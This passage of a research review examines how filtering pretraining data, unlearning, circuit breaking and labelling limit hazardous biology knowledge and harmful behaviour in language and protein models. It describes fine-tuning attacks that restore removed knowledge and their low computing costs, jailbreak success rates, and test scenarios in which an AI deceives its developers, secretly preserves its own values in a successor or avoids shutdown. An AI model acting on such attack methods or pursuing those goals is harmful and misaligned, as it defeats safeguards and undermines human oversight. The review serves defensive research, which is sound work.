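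These slowdowns can also be expressed as model sizes. Rathi and Radford matched the amount of training text to each model's size. When text grows in proportion to the number of weights, the computing needed for training grows with the square of that number. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the document-filtered model with 1.8 billion weights predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million. With token removal, the model does only about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million weights.

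That is smaller than any model in the unfiltered series, which starts at 61 million. By the same reasoning, the series spans a factor of only about 900 in computing, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the line beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained. The figure is best read as a rough estimate, but the conclusion that token removal had a much stronger effect than document filtering doesn't depend on the exact number.

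Rathi and Radford point out that loss also gives token filtering an unfair advantage, because the method acts directly on the quantity the test measures. So they also fine-tuned their largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States. They didn't test the smaller models this way, since even the unfiltered ones were too weak for the exams to show a difference.

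In a third test, the models wrote free-form answers to common health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times less likely, while document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model correctly gave contaminated food as the cause. The document-filtered model's answer also mentioned food but confused botulism with other kinds of food poisoning. A model trained with loss masking gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

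### Why the gap grows with scale

The slowdown grew with model size for every method that Rathi and Radford tried. Unfiltered models get better at medicine as they grow because they have more medical text to learn from and more capacity to retain it. Filtered models have only the medical text that the filter missed and what they can infer from other subjects, so they improve more slowly and their line on the logarithmic plot is flatter.

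A small calculation shows what a flatter line does to the slowdown. Suppose the filtered models' loss is a · C^(−β), with β smaller than α. The unfiltered model that matches a filtered one needs only C^(β/α) units of computing, so the slowdown is

C / C^(β/α) = C^(1 − β/α)

If β is half of α, a hundred times more computing makes the slowdown ten times larger. The slowdown grows because the unfiltered model's lead grows, even though the filter is no better at catching documents.

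The same trend appears in models that work with proteins instead of words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Aaron Maiwald and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere trained versions of ESM-2, an open protein model, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and ESM-2 learns by predicting amino acids hidden during training. They used several filters, from one that removed only the proteins of viruses that infect humans to one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

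One of their tests measures how well a model predicts the effects of mutations on a protein. The model ranks a set of mutations, and the score is the rank correlation with laboratory measurements, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model. For models trained without any viral proteins, it rose by 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

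The 36% is quite uncertain. It comes from only 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 13% to 60%. Maiwald and colleagues trained each version only once because of the cost, so they don't know how much two runs on the same data would differ. But the gap on viral proteins also grew with model size when they measured loss, and they cite the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion weights.

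This is encouraging for developers of much larger models, but the trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford suggest that the curve could be U-shaped, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past the filter. Chang and colleagues found that larger models gain more from each exposure to a fact, which supports this possibility. Three of the four filtering experiments used models with at most 7 billion weights, and Chen and colleagues describe theirs only as medium-sized.

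### One viral family

An average over all viruses can hide large differences between them. In the largest protein model trained without viral proteins, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the damage to prediction of hidden amino acids, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences. Retroviruses also make up only 6 of the 31 sets of mutation measurements but account for over half of the total drop in score.

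For most other families, the effect on mutation prediction was small or uncertain. The score for retroviruses fell by 0.342. It fell by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza, even though the filter had removed every influenza protein it could identify. The score for flaviviruses, the family that includes dengue and Zika, fell by 0.294, but that figure comes from only three sets of measurements, so the true effect could be zero.

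Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering increased loss the most in the families that the unfiltered model predicted best, with retroviruses at the top. Filtering can't remove an ability that the model wouldn't have acquired anyway, so the small drop for a family like influenza may be due more to ESM-2's relative weakness on viral proteins than to filtering. As with Chen and colleagues' weapons questions, the experiment can't show how the filter would affect a stronger model.

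When the researchers filtered only some viral families out of the training data for a model with 650 million weights, its performance on the others was largely unaffected. This limits the damage to legitimate research, but a developer can't count on removing one dangerous family to weaken the model on another that the filter doesn't cover. The broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest and increased this model's loss on viral proteins by 0.161, compared with 0.102 for the narrowest.

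All of these tests measure a model's predictions, and a model may hold knowledge that its predictions don't reveal. Scale, an AI company that worked with several universities, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biological models like the genome model Evo 2. Maiwald and colleagues used their models' internal activity to predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds. In the largest model, filtering lowered the accuracy of these predictions for viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points, so the internal activity had also become slightly less useful.

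### What neighbouring subjects lose

Filtering could easily damage knowledge of subjects close to the forget domain. In Rathi and Radford's exam tests, token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on more distant subjects. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filters mainly hurt chemistry and biology, so they judged their filters mostly by the trade-off between preserving those subjects and removing weapons knowledge. The threshold they chose caused no significant loss. Mathematics scores rose at some thresholds and fell at others, probably because of noise.

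O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points. Adding the classifier during annealing reduced the drop to 0.1 points, so the classifier seems to have saved some useful text. The same model gained seven points on a test of guessing a passage's last word, which is unrelated to biology. Elsewhere the paper reports a score almost five points higher for the unfiltered model on that test, so much of the gain may be noise. Differences of a point or two on the other tests may be noise too.

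To measure damage to harmless biology knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used the high-school and college biology questions from MMLU. They left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That is reasonable if the aim is a clean test, but virology is one of the subjects most likely to have suffered. If the filter makes the model worse at helping a medical student with virology, this test won't detect it.

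Removing viral proteins from the training data barely affected the protein models' performance on other proteins. Loss on non-viral proteins changed by at most 0.008, and predictions of which parts of a protein touch improved slightly in the largest models. Models seem to learn little about other proteins from viral ones. Topics in human writing overlap much more. A text on vaccines covers medicine, biology and viruses, so removing it affects what a model learns about all three.

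### Why loss is a poor measure of danger

A slowdown of 7,000 doesn't mean a filtered model is 7,000 times less dangerous, because loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens in a paper on a dangerous virus are ordinary words or routine science. Two models can have the same average loss while only one of them can supply the few tokens that matter to a weapon maker. A model can also lose a great deal of general medical vocabulary but keep one hazardous detail.

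Medicine is also an imperfect substitute for weapons knowledge. Rathi and Radford chose it because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. But medicine is a common subject on the web, and hazardous biology is surely far less common. An unfiltered model would have learned less about the rarer subject, so the slowdown from filtering it could be quite different.

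Multiple-choice questions come closer to measuring usable knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP-Bio tests facts, while helping with a biological weapon may also take skills such as interpreting images and using software tools. Test results for protein models are even harder to relate to usable knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues write that no benchmark yet exists for translating a change in loss or rank correlation into a change in biological risk.

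## Testing whether removed knowledge comes back

A filtered model can regain missing knowledge in several ways. Someone with the weights can train it on the removed subject, or on other subjects that bring some of the knowledge back. Any user can paste the missing information into the prompt or have the model search for it. A capable model might also infer some of the missing knowledge from the text that the filter kept.

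### Training the model on the missing subject

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their own filtered models by fine-tuning them on the hazardous papers they had used to build the filter. The fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the amount of text used in pretraining. None of the ten earlier studies they list went beyond 3,000 steps.

The filtered models' scores on hazardous questions rose during this training but were still well below the unfiltered model's at the end. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

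In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald and colleagues summarize this result by saying that it takes up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance, which wrongly suggests that the models had fully recovered by then. A full recovery with this method would need more training, and nobody knows how much more. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that a better attack than theirs probably exists, so recovery might take fewer than 305 million tokens.

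Other filtered models recovered after far less training. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, chose medicine as the knowledge to remove. They filtered out the documents that were most strongly medical, which made up 20% of the tokens in their corpus. They then fine-tuned the filtered model on medical research articles until it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. For a model with a billion weights, this took about 100,000 tokens, roughly 1/3,000 of the number O'Brien and colleagues used without reaching full recovery.

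Much of this difference probably comes from the tests. A model can learn to predict the distinctive style and vocabulary of research articles without learning many facts. The unfiltered model that the filtered one had to match had trained on educational web pages, so it had little practice with research articles. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their models could answer questions about particular facts, which is closer to what a weapon maker would want. Their unfiltered model had also trained on over 25 times as much text, so the filtered models had more to catch up on.

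Exam scores can also rise without a model relearning the removed knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with false content, and added the results to the last stage of pretraining. They expected this to make their filtered models harder to retrain, but it often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions. They suspect that the false papers still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. Better guessing may also explain some of the improvement after an attack with real papers.

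### The price of a recovery run

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the attack by O'Brien and colleagues would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues reported about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which Maiwald and colleagues take to cover all four fine-tuning runs. Each run would then need close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. If each run had taken 17 hours on both chips, it would have cost $170. The $50 figure is more likely, because at the speed O'Brien and colleagues measured in pretraining, a single chip would complete one run in just under nine hours.

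The $50 pays for only a partial recovery, not a full reversal of the filter, as Maiwald and colleagues put it. A run ten times as long would still cost only $500.

Maiwald and colleagues also measured recovery directly, by fine-tuning their filtered protein models on the viral proteins they had removed. They counted a model as recovered once it matched the unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much computing recovery took when the models were tested on predicting hidden amino acids. One exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. They calculated the cost for the largest model at $4 per hour on an H100 chip, and the other costs here use the same rate.

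| Model size | Computing needed (exaFLOPs) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million weights or fewer | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

The costs are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict the effects of mutations cost less, about $16 to $23 in computing.

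The table covers viruses that infect bacteria and unclassified viruses. Performance on more dangerous viruses came back sooner. In the model with 650 million weights, recovery took about $4 to $6 of training for the group of pathogens that most concern biosecurity experts. For influenza A, the model had already caught up at the first test, after at most $2 of training.

The recovered models also seem as useful as unfiltered ones. Maiwald and colleagues further trained three versions of the largest model on laboratory measurements of mutations, then tested them on viral proteins left out of that training. The recovered version's rank correlation was within 0.001 of the unfiltered version's, while the filtered version's was 0.063 lower. But recovery slightly worsened performance on non-viral proteins. In the model with 650 million weights, loss on these proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, a larger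 change than filtering had caused.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the genome model Evo 2 on the viral genomes that its training data filter had excluded. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this improved some abilities that could be misused. But there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the lost ability came back.

All of these prices are for computing only and leave out the cost of the data, which O'Brien and colleagues think may be the main obstacle. They estimate that a good collection for fine-tuning could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert work. The WMDP papers and test questions cost over $200,000 to produce. The papers are also fairly harmless by design, so dangerous text could be harder to collect. Maiwald and colleagues also leave out the cost of data, but this matters less for proteins because most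 of the relevant sequences are in public databases.

The prices also apply only to an attacker who knows how to fine-tune a model. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people who might want to misuse a model currently lack this skill. The need for this skill is probably a weak barrier, since anyone who can manage a short run can also manage a long one. Checking the result may be harder. Researchers can tell that a model has recovered the removed knowledge because they have an answer key and an unfiltered model for comparison. An attacker who doesn't know the dangerous facts can't easily tell whether the retrained model is getting them right.

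### Filtering compared with unlearning

Unlearning is much cheaper for the developer than filtering because it works on an existing model, but unlearned knowledge tends to return quickly. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a model until its activations on the forget domain resemble a random pattern. They fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted the articles as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion weights, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many.

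RMU's weakness shows up only during the fine-tuning attack. Before the attack, the model treated with RMU had a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, so it seemed to have less medical knowledge. Its loss then dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models' loss fell gradually.

Document filtering therefore has a small advantage over unlearning in this experiment, though O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering lasted more than ten times as long as other safeguards. This experiment measured how well the model predicts medical articles, while theirs tested whether a model could answer questions about hazardous biology. The unlearning methods also differed, so neither result applies to filtering in general.

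Three other papers from 2026 show that unlearning is easy to reverse. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reports that a common unlearning method called NPO lowered a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 26%, about the level of guessing. Fine-tuning on only 60 samples of the removed material raised it to 63%. The paper's own defence kept it to 36%. That is a large improvement, but 60 samples is far fewer than the roughly 80,000 examples that O'Brien and colleagues used.

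*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) covers a wider range of unlearning methods, including some designed to resist this kind of attack. The researchers trained the unlearned models on 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions and tested them on 255 others. None of the methods prevented the models from relearning. Training on exam questions could also teach a model to guess better, so part of the rise in scores may not reflect recovered knowledge.

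But there is also evidence that the knowledge itself survives unlearning. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that cutting connections out of an unlearned model, or editing its weights directly, could restore much of the forgotten knowledge, often to nearly the original level. These edits don't give the model any new text to learn from, so the facts must still have been in its weights.

Glarou and Jaggi tried to combine the strengths of both approaches by filtering the data and also suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that changed the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical documents the filter had removed. The table gives how many million tokens of medical text each model then needed to match an unfiltered model.

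| Model size | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token removal | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Adding RMU, an unlearning method, after filtering made little difference. In the largest model, suppression during pretraining made the removed knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone did, with almost no loss of performance on general text. Performance on biology fell a little more than it did with filtering alone.

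The suppressed model also lost part of its advantage as the attack went on. By the end, it was no worse at medical questions than a model trained with token removal, but still worse than one trained with document filtering alone. Two million tokens is also less than 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack, so suppression has yet to pass a test of that length.

### Whether larger models recover more easily

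Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller fraction of their pretraining to recover removed knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for predicting hidden amino acids, and they note the contradiction.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the two groups trained their models. Rathi and Radford increased pretraining text in proportion to model size, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens. If two models need the same number of tokens to recover, but one had ten times as much pretraining, its recovery tokens are a ten times smaller fraction of its pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi's results for document filtering show this effect. Between the smallest and the largest model, the tokens needed fell only from 0.13 million to 0.10 million, but pretraining grew about ninefold, so the fraction fell about twelvefold.

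That doesn't explain everything, since the protein models needed more tokens as they grew, not just a larger fraction. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. The larger models learned more from each step, but filtering had left them further behind the unfiltered models, and this larger gap outweighed the faster learning. The trend is clearest between 150 million and 650 million weights. Each token takes about four times as much computing at 3 billion weights as at 650 million, and after adjusting for this, the ranges for the two largest models overlap.

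An attacker has to pay for the total computing, so the fraction of pretraining it represents matters little. The total rose with model size in the protein models and in Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models, because a larger model needs more computing to process each token. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a protein model with 300 billion weights would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. This is a long extrapolation, but a small company or a well-funded group could afford that amount.

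### Training on other subjects

Many organisations fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes, which could break a safeguard by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia articles for about as long as in the hostile runs, the models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change, but the team's post-training safeguard quickly failed.

*Beyond Forgetting* found that fine-tuning unlearned models on a few samples of unrelated text did not bring the forgotten knowledge back, but a few samples on related harmless subjects restored it fully. Fine-tuning on hazardous cybersecurity material even restored forgotten biology, and fine-tuning on hazardous biology restored forgotten cybersecurity. Unlearning seems to have suppressed both subjects in a similar way, so undoing it for one also undid it for the other. O'Brien and colleagues trained on far more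 unrelated text, which may be why their post-training safeguard failed.

Filtered protein models regained some performance on the removed subject without training on any data from it. Maiwald and colleagues trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only. Its rank correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before this training. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed 33% of the gap.

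The training data were of a kind the filter was meant to allow, so the filter had not failed. The model had learned to predict the effects of mutations in general, and some of that skill carried over to viruses. An unfiltered model with the same extra training was still clearly better on viral proteins. But the carryover suggests that a filter is better at keeping out isolated facts than skills that also have many harmless uses.

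### Supplying the information in the prompt

Users of a hosted model usually can't retrain it, but they can put hazardous text in a prompt. To test how well filtered models use such text, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from their collection of hazardous papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each one. An expert was supposed to be able to answer the questions from memory, while anyone else would find them hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The researchers tested the models both closed-book, with only the question in the prompt, and open-book, with the abstract included. On the open-book test, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one.

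O'Brien and colleagues then added circuit breaking, the post-training method that had failed after fine-tuning on Wikipedia. Circuit breaking adds small parts to several layers of the model and trains them to preserve the activations on harmless text but make them as unlike the originals as possible on harmful text, so that later layers can't use the harmful information. A model with both safeguards struggled with the hazardous questions even when the answer was in the prompt.

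Adding circuit breaking also made filtered models robust to prompts that contained 16 solved questions as examples, to which they had been more vulnerable than circuit-broken models. It made them more resistant to attacks that tamper with the activations directly, but made little difference against fine-tuning.

None of the models withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together, probably because fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking and the supplied text then makes up for what the filter removed. Circuit breaking therefore protects an open-weight model against supplied text only until someone fine-tunes the model. On a hosted service that doesn't offer fine-tuning, the protection lasts as long as the provider keeps circuit breaking in place.

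A provider may not want this protection for every user, because a model that can't use hazardous biology in its prompt is also less useful to a vaccine researcher. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in filtered models still being able to use information in their prompts. A provider could give only trusted users a version with access to a database of sensitive papers.

The open-book test is also deliberately easy, because each answer is in a single abstract given to the model. Someone planning a weapon would have to find the right papers, combine them and notice what they leave out. A filtered model might be much worse at this than an unfiltered one, because it lacks the background knowledge that specialists take for granted. But it might do well if it is good enough at learning from a few examples. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility for very capable models with search tools.

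### Working out what the filter removed

A model might also reconstruct missing knowledge from hints that remain in its training data. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, because the facts the model combines are in its weights, not in the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on statements of an unnamed city's distance from various known cities. No document named the city, but the models could then identify it as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it. The effect was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex patterns.

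As with the unnamed city, a filter could remove every document that states a hazardous detail and leave hundreds that each reveal a little about it. A topic classifier may not flag any of these, since each is harmless by itself.

The filtering experiments so far show little sign that models piece removed facts together from the remaining data. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models should have scored above chance on the cloze questions if they had worked out the facts from other biology, but they did not. Maiwald and colleagues also conclude that their protein models needed data from a viral family to model it well, and didn't readily generalise from other families.

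Rathi and Radford compared loss masking, which lets a model see medical words during training, with token removal, which hides them. Models trained with loss masking needed only about a quarter as much fine-tuning to recover the removed knowledge. This may be a small sign that they had inferred something about medicine, but they may simply have become used to medical words.

All of these models were small, and none had been trained to reason at length before answering. A stronger model could work out some of the missing knowledge by combining general principles over many steps. It would probably recover troubleshooting skills before specific experimental findings. Someone who understands laboratory work can often figure out why a procedure failed, but deducing which of many possible mutations makes a virus spread more easily is much harder because it usually depends on experimental results.

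Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful even if very capable models could work around it. A model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the dangerous subject, which would give a runtime gate more text to check.

Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating its weights while in use, would raise the same problem as fine-tuning, because a filtered model could relearn the removed knowledge from papers its users show it. The developer would then have to filter what the model learns from after release as well as the original training data.

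## Using training data to change how a model behaves

The filters described so far remove knowledge, but developers also select training data to change a model's propensities, such as how readily it insults people, helps with a harmful request or deceives its developers.

Developers can use training data to change a model's behaviour in four ways. Suppose the pretraining corpus contains a forum post that insults a religious group. The developer can delete the post, or have a language model rewrite it as a passage that reports its claims and explains why they are false and harmful. The developer can also keep the post but label it as harmful, so that the model being trained learns what kind of text goes with the label. Or the developer can leave the post alone and add documents that show better behaviour, such as conversations in which an assistant declines to write insults.

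Only deletion leaves the model knowing less about the behaviour the developer wants to prevent, which may make the model worse at recognising it.

### Deleting toxic text

Developers have long removed toxic text, such as insults and hate speech, from pretraining data. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on differently selected data to test the effects. They found a trade-off between performance on standard benchmarks and the risk of producing toxic text, and concluded that no filter suits every purpose. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that the toxicity filters in that study also made models worse at recognising toxic text.

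Li, Chen and colleagues suspected that a model with a poor grasp of toxicity would be harder to correct in post-training. Their reasoning is geometric. A language model seems to represent many features of a text, including whether it is toxic, as directions in the space of its activations. It has more features to represent than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of a feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

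Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is a direction of length 1, so E is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as one of them. If toxicity is heavily entangled with informal speech, for example, pushing the activations away from toxicity will also make the model worse at informal speech.

The first test of this idea used a tiny model with twelve features and only four dimensions. Some overlap is unavoidable at that size, and the largest entanglement can't be lower than √(8/44), or about 0.43. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8 as they became more common. Deleting most toxic text could therefore leave a model unable to separate toxicity cleanly from harmless features.

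The main experiment used Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Li, Chen and colleagues trained versions of it on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of toxic content. The share of 4chan text ranged from zero to 25%. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One was activation steering, which finds a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the activations away from it as the model generates text. Another was DPO, a form of post-training that uses pairs of answers and makes the better one in each pair more likely. An automatic service scored the toxicity of the results from 0 (least toxic) to 100 (most toxic).

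| Correction | Clean data only | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before correction and less toxic after every kind of correction. Its advantage ranged from under 2 points with ordinary fine-tuning to 20 points with weak steering. Weak steering raised the model's loss on ordinary web text only from 2.62 to 2.65. Strong steering raised it to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the strongly steered clean model, so the 4chan model reached its very low toxicity score partly by losing general ability.

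With steering, the benefit was greatest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and it shrank at higher shares. The best share for a much larger model could be quite different, and Li, Chen and colleagues advise developers to find it by experiment. They also attacked the models with automatically generated jailbreaks. With strong steering, the attacks worked on 46% of prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the model trained with 4chan text. The test used only 200 prompts, so the gap could be due to chance.

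This approach suits a hosted model better than an open-weight one. Steering happens while the model runs, so anyone who has the weights can leave it out and end up with the more toxic of the two models.

### Refusing questions on a filtered subject

If a model must see toxic text to learn to avoid it, it might also need to know about a dangerous subject to learn to refuse questions about it. Refusals are still useful after filtering, because a filtered model may otherwise make up an answer, as one did when it blamed botulism on bullying.

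Removing a subject from the training data can make a model harder to control on that subject, as earlier studies found for toxic text, but it doesn't always. Rathi and Radford found that after refusal training, their token-filtered models were better at refusing medical questions than an unfiltered model was.

The difference may come from what a model has to recognise. To refuse medical questions, it only has to recognise the topic, which doesn't require information about treatments. Recognising toxicity depends more on how people use words, since the same word can be an insult in one post and part of a complaint about insults in another. Token filtering also keeps the rest of each document, so the model is still trained on the kinds of text in which medical subjects come up. In the token removal version, the placeholders might even act as labels for medical passages.

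Refusing only hazardous biology would be harder than refusing all of medicine, because the model would have to distinguish dangerous questions about viruses from ordinary ones. A model that knows little about viruses might refuse both.

### Labelling good and bad text

Labels let a developer keep harmful text in the corpus while limiting its effect on the finished model's behaviour. This method is called conditional training, because the model learns the probability of a text given its label:

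p(text | label)

When the model is in use, the developer puts the label for good text into the prompt, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed this label in training. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of training on such preferences. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training produced less toxic models than fine-tuning did, at a size of about 100 million weights.

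Li, Chen and colleagues compared their own method with two kinds of label that another group proposed in 2023. One is a numerical toxicity score added to each passage, and the other is a sentence stating whether the passage is toxic. On the prompts used for the table above, the labels lowered the toxicity score of the model's replies from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, respectively. On a second set of prompts, designed to provoke toxic replies, they lowered it only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. A label in the prompt therefore seems to be a fairly weak safeguard when the rest of the prompt encourages a toxic reply.

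### Safety Pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combine rewriting, labels and added examples in one method. It has four steps:

1. A classifier sorts web documents into safe and unsafe.
2. A language model rewrites unsafe documents. It keeps the useful facts but adds context about why the material is dangerous and when it is acceptable to discuss it.
3. A language model turns the most harmful documents into conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses, explains why and sometimes offers a safe alternative. These conversations go into the pretraining data, so the model starts learning to refuse long before post-training.
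4. The developer inserts a special tag into harmful documents at random places, with a 5% chance at every token. A document of 1,000 tokens gets about 50 tags.

Because the tags are scattered through the text, the model learns that one could come next at any point in a harmful passage. The probability it assigns to the tag then works as a running estimate of how harmful the text has become, without a separate classifier.

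The SafeBeam search procedure uses the estimate while the model writes a reply. Ordinary beam search keeps several unfinished replies, extends each and retains the most probable. Sam and colleagues ran SafeBeam with ten unfinished replies, discarding the half most likely to be followed by the harm tag. Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car. Some unfinished replies explain how to defeat the lock, while others suggest calling a locksmith. If the model gives the tag a higher probability after the replies about defeating the lock, SafeBeam drops them and continues with the others.

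Maini and colleagues report that, on standard safety tests, the success rate of attacks fell from 38.8% to 8.4% with their models, with no loss of performance on general tasks. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave SafeBeam out, but the effects of training on the rewritten documents and refusals remain in the weights.

### When to start

Safety Pretraining changes the data from the beginning of pretraining. Sam and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on that method, tested whether a later start would be better. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Some models trained from the start on data that included the rewritten documents and refusals, and in some versions the harm tags. Others trained only on safe documents for the first 20% or 60% of training before switching to that data, and others never switched.

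The best time to switch depended on how the models generated text. With ordinary sampling, switching after 20% or 60% gave the safest models, both before and after post-training. With SafeBeam, switching at the start was best, perhaps because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant. But SafeBeam models resisted automatically generated jailbreaks better if the switch came after 20% or 60%.

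The researchers also fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. After this fine-tuning, a switch at about 20% gave the best results with ordinary sampling. The researchers suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety.

Before post-training, the model that never switched from safe-only data was the least safe under ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues treat it as equivalent to the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues, but that comparison is too broad because O'Brien and colleagues removed one dangerous subject, while the safe-only data excluded unsafe text on every subject. The tests mainly measure how often a model complies with a harmful request, not whether its answer would be useful.

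Switching to new data didn't noticeably damage general ability. Average scores on seven standard tests ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that switched at the start scored highest. Under ordinary sampling, models that switched early complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused a few more harmless requests but gave more helpful answers to the rest.

The evidence for an ideal time to introduce safety data is weak. A model that switches earlier is also trained on more of it, so timing and quantity change together. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data didn't consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing matters too. But the variation they report for ordinary sampling appears to come from generating several replies with each model, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if they repeated the pretraining.

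### Whether stories about bad AI make AI worse

Science fiction and AI safety research on the internet include many descriptions of AI systems that lie, seek power or turn against people. A model trained on this text might come to treat such behaviour as expected of an AI. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions.

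In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the idea, comparing four models with 6.9 billion weights each. One was trained on ordinary data and shared its pretraining with the unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues. For another, the researchers used a list of terms to remove most text about AI, along with negative text about other intelligent non-human characters. They replaced the removed text, 9.3% of the main pretraining data, with repeats of other documents. The remaining two models were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

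To test the models, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice between one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it preserve the AI's own values. The misaligned action always offers something useful for many different goals, such as avoiding a shutdown or gaining resources.

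The synthetic documents covered the same situations as 2,671 of these questions, with roughly 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents per question. They included news articles, research papers and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, to test whether the effects carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

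| Training data | Situations in the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the other situations. The bad examples raised the rate by only 6 points in the situations they described and had no effect elsewhere. Each question had two options, so a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. The model trained on extra bad examples scored close to that, so its score is weak evidence that it had learned to prefer misaligned actions.

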